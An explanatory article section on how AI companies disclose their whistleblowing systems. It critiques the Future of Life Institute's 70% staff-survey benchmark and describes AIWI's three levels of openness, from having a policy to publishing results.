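### The missing survey scores

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, says good evidence from staff would be at least one anonymised survey in which 70% or more agree with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear". This benchmark has no legal force, and the Institute does not explain why it chose 70%.

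The result would depend heavily on the wording. In 2025, NHS staff in England would have met the benchmark on raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice but missed it on speaking up about anything. The invented company would reach exactly 70% on comfort with reporting a severe risk, despite its testing team's answers. The benchmark also sets no minimum response rate, and its statement covers whether staff are afraid to speak up but not whether they think it would be futile.

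Neither the Institute nor AIWI mentions any AI company that has published a staff-survey score on speaking up. AIWI says no major AI company publishes any measure of how well its whistleblowing system works.

AIWI is campaigning to change this, and it also supported the Institute's research on policy quality, so the two are not fully independent. It distinguishes three levels of openness:

| Level | What the company makes public |
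|---|---|
| 0 | That it has a whistleblowing policy |
| 1 | The policy itself, including how investigations work |
| 2 | Results, such as the number of reports, retaliation complaints, and surveys of whether staff know and trust the system |

AIWI asks every AI company to reach at least level 1. Its table lists only OpenAI at level 1 and no company at level 2, although Anthropic's policy is now public too. AIWI argues that companies would lose nothing by publishing their policies, because the policies contain no trade secrets. On publishing results, it cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

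Companies have more to lose from publishing results than from publishing a policy. The first AI developer to report that only 55% of its staff feel secure would look worse than competitors that report nothing. AIWI's levels partly address this by rewarding openness whatever the results. A company could reach level 2 with figures showing that its whistleblowers were dissatisfied, but under the Institute's benchmark it would get no credit until its score reached 70%.
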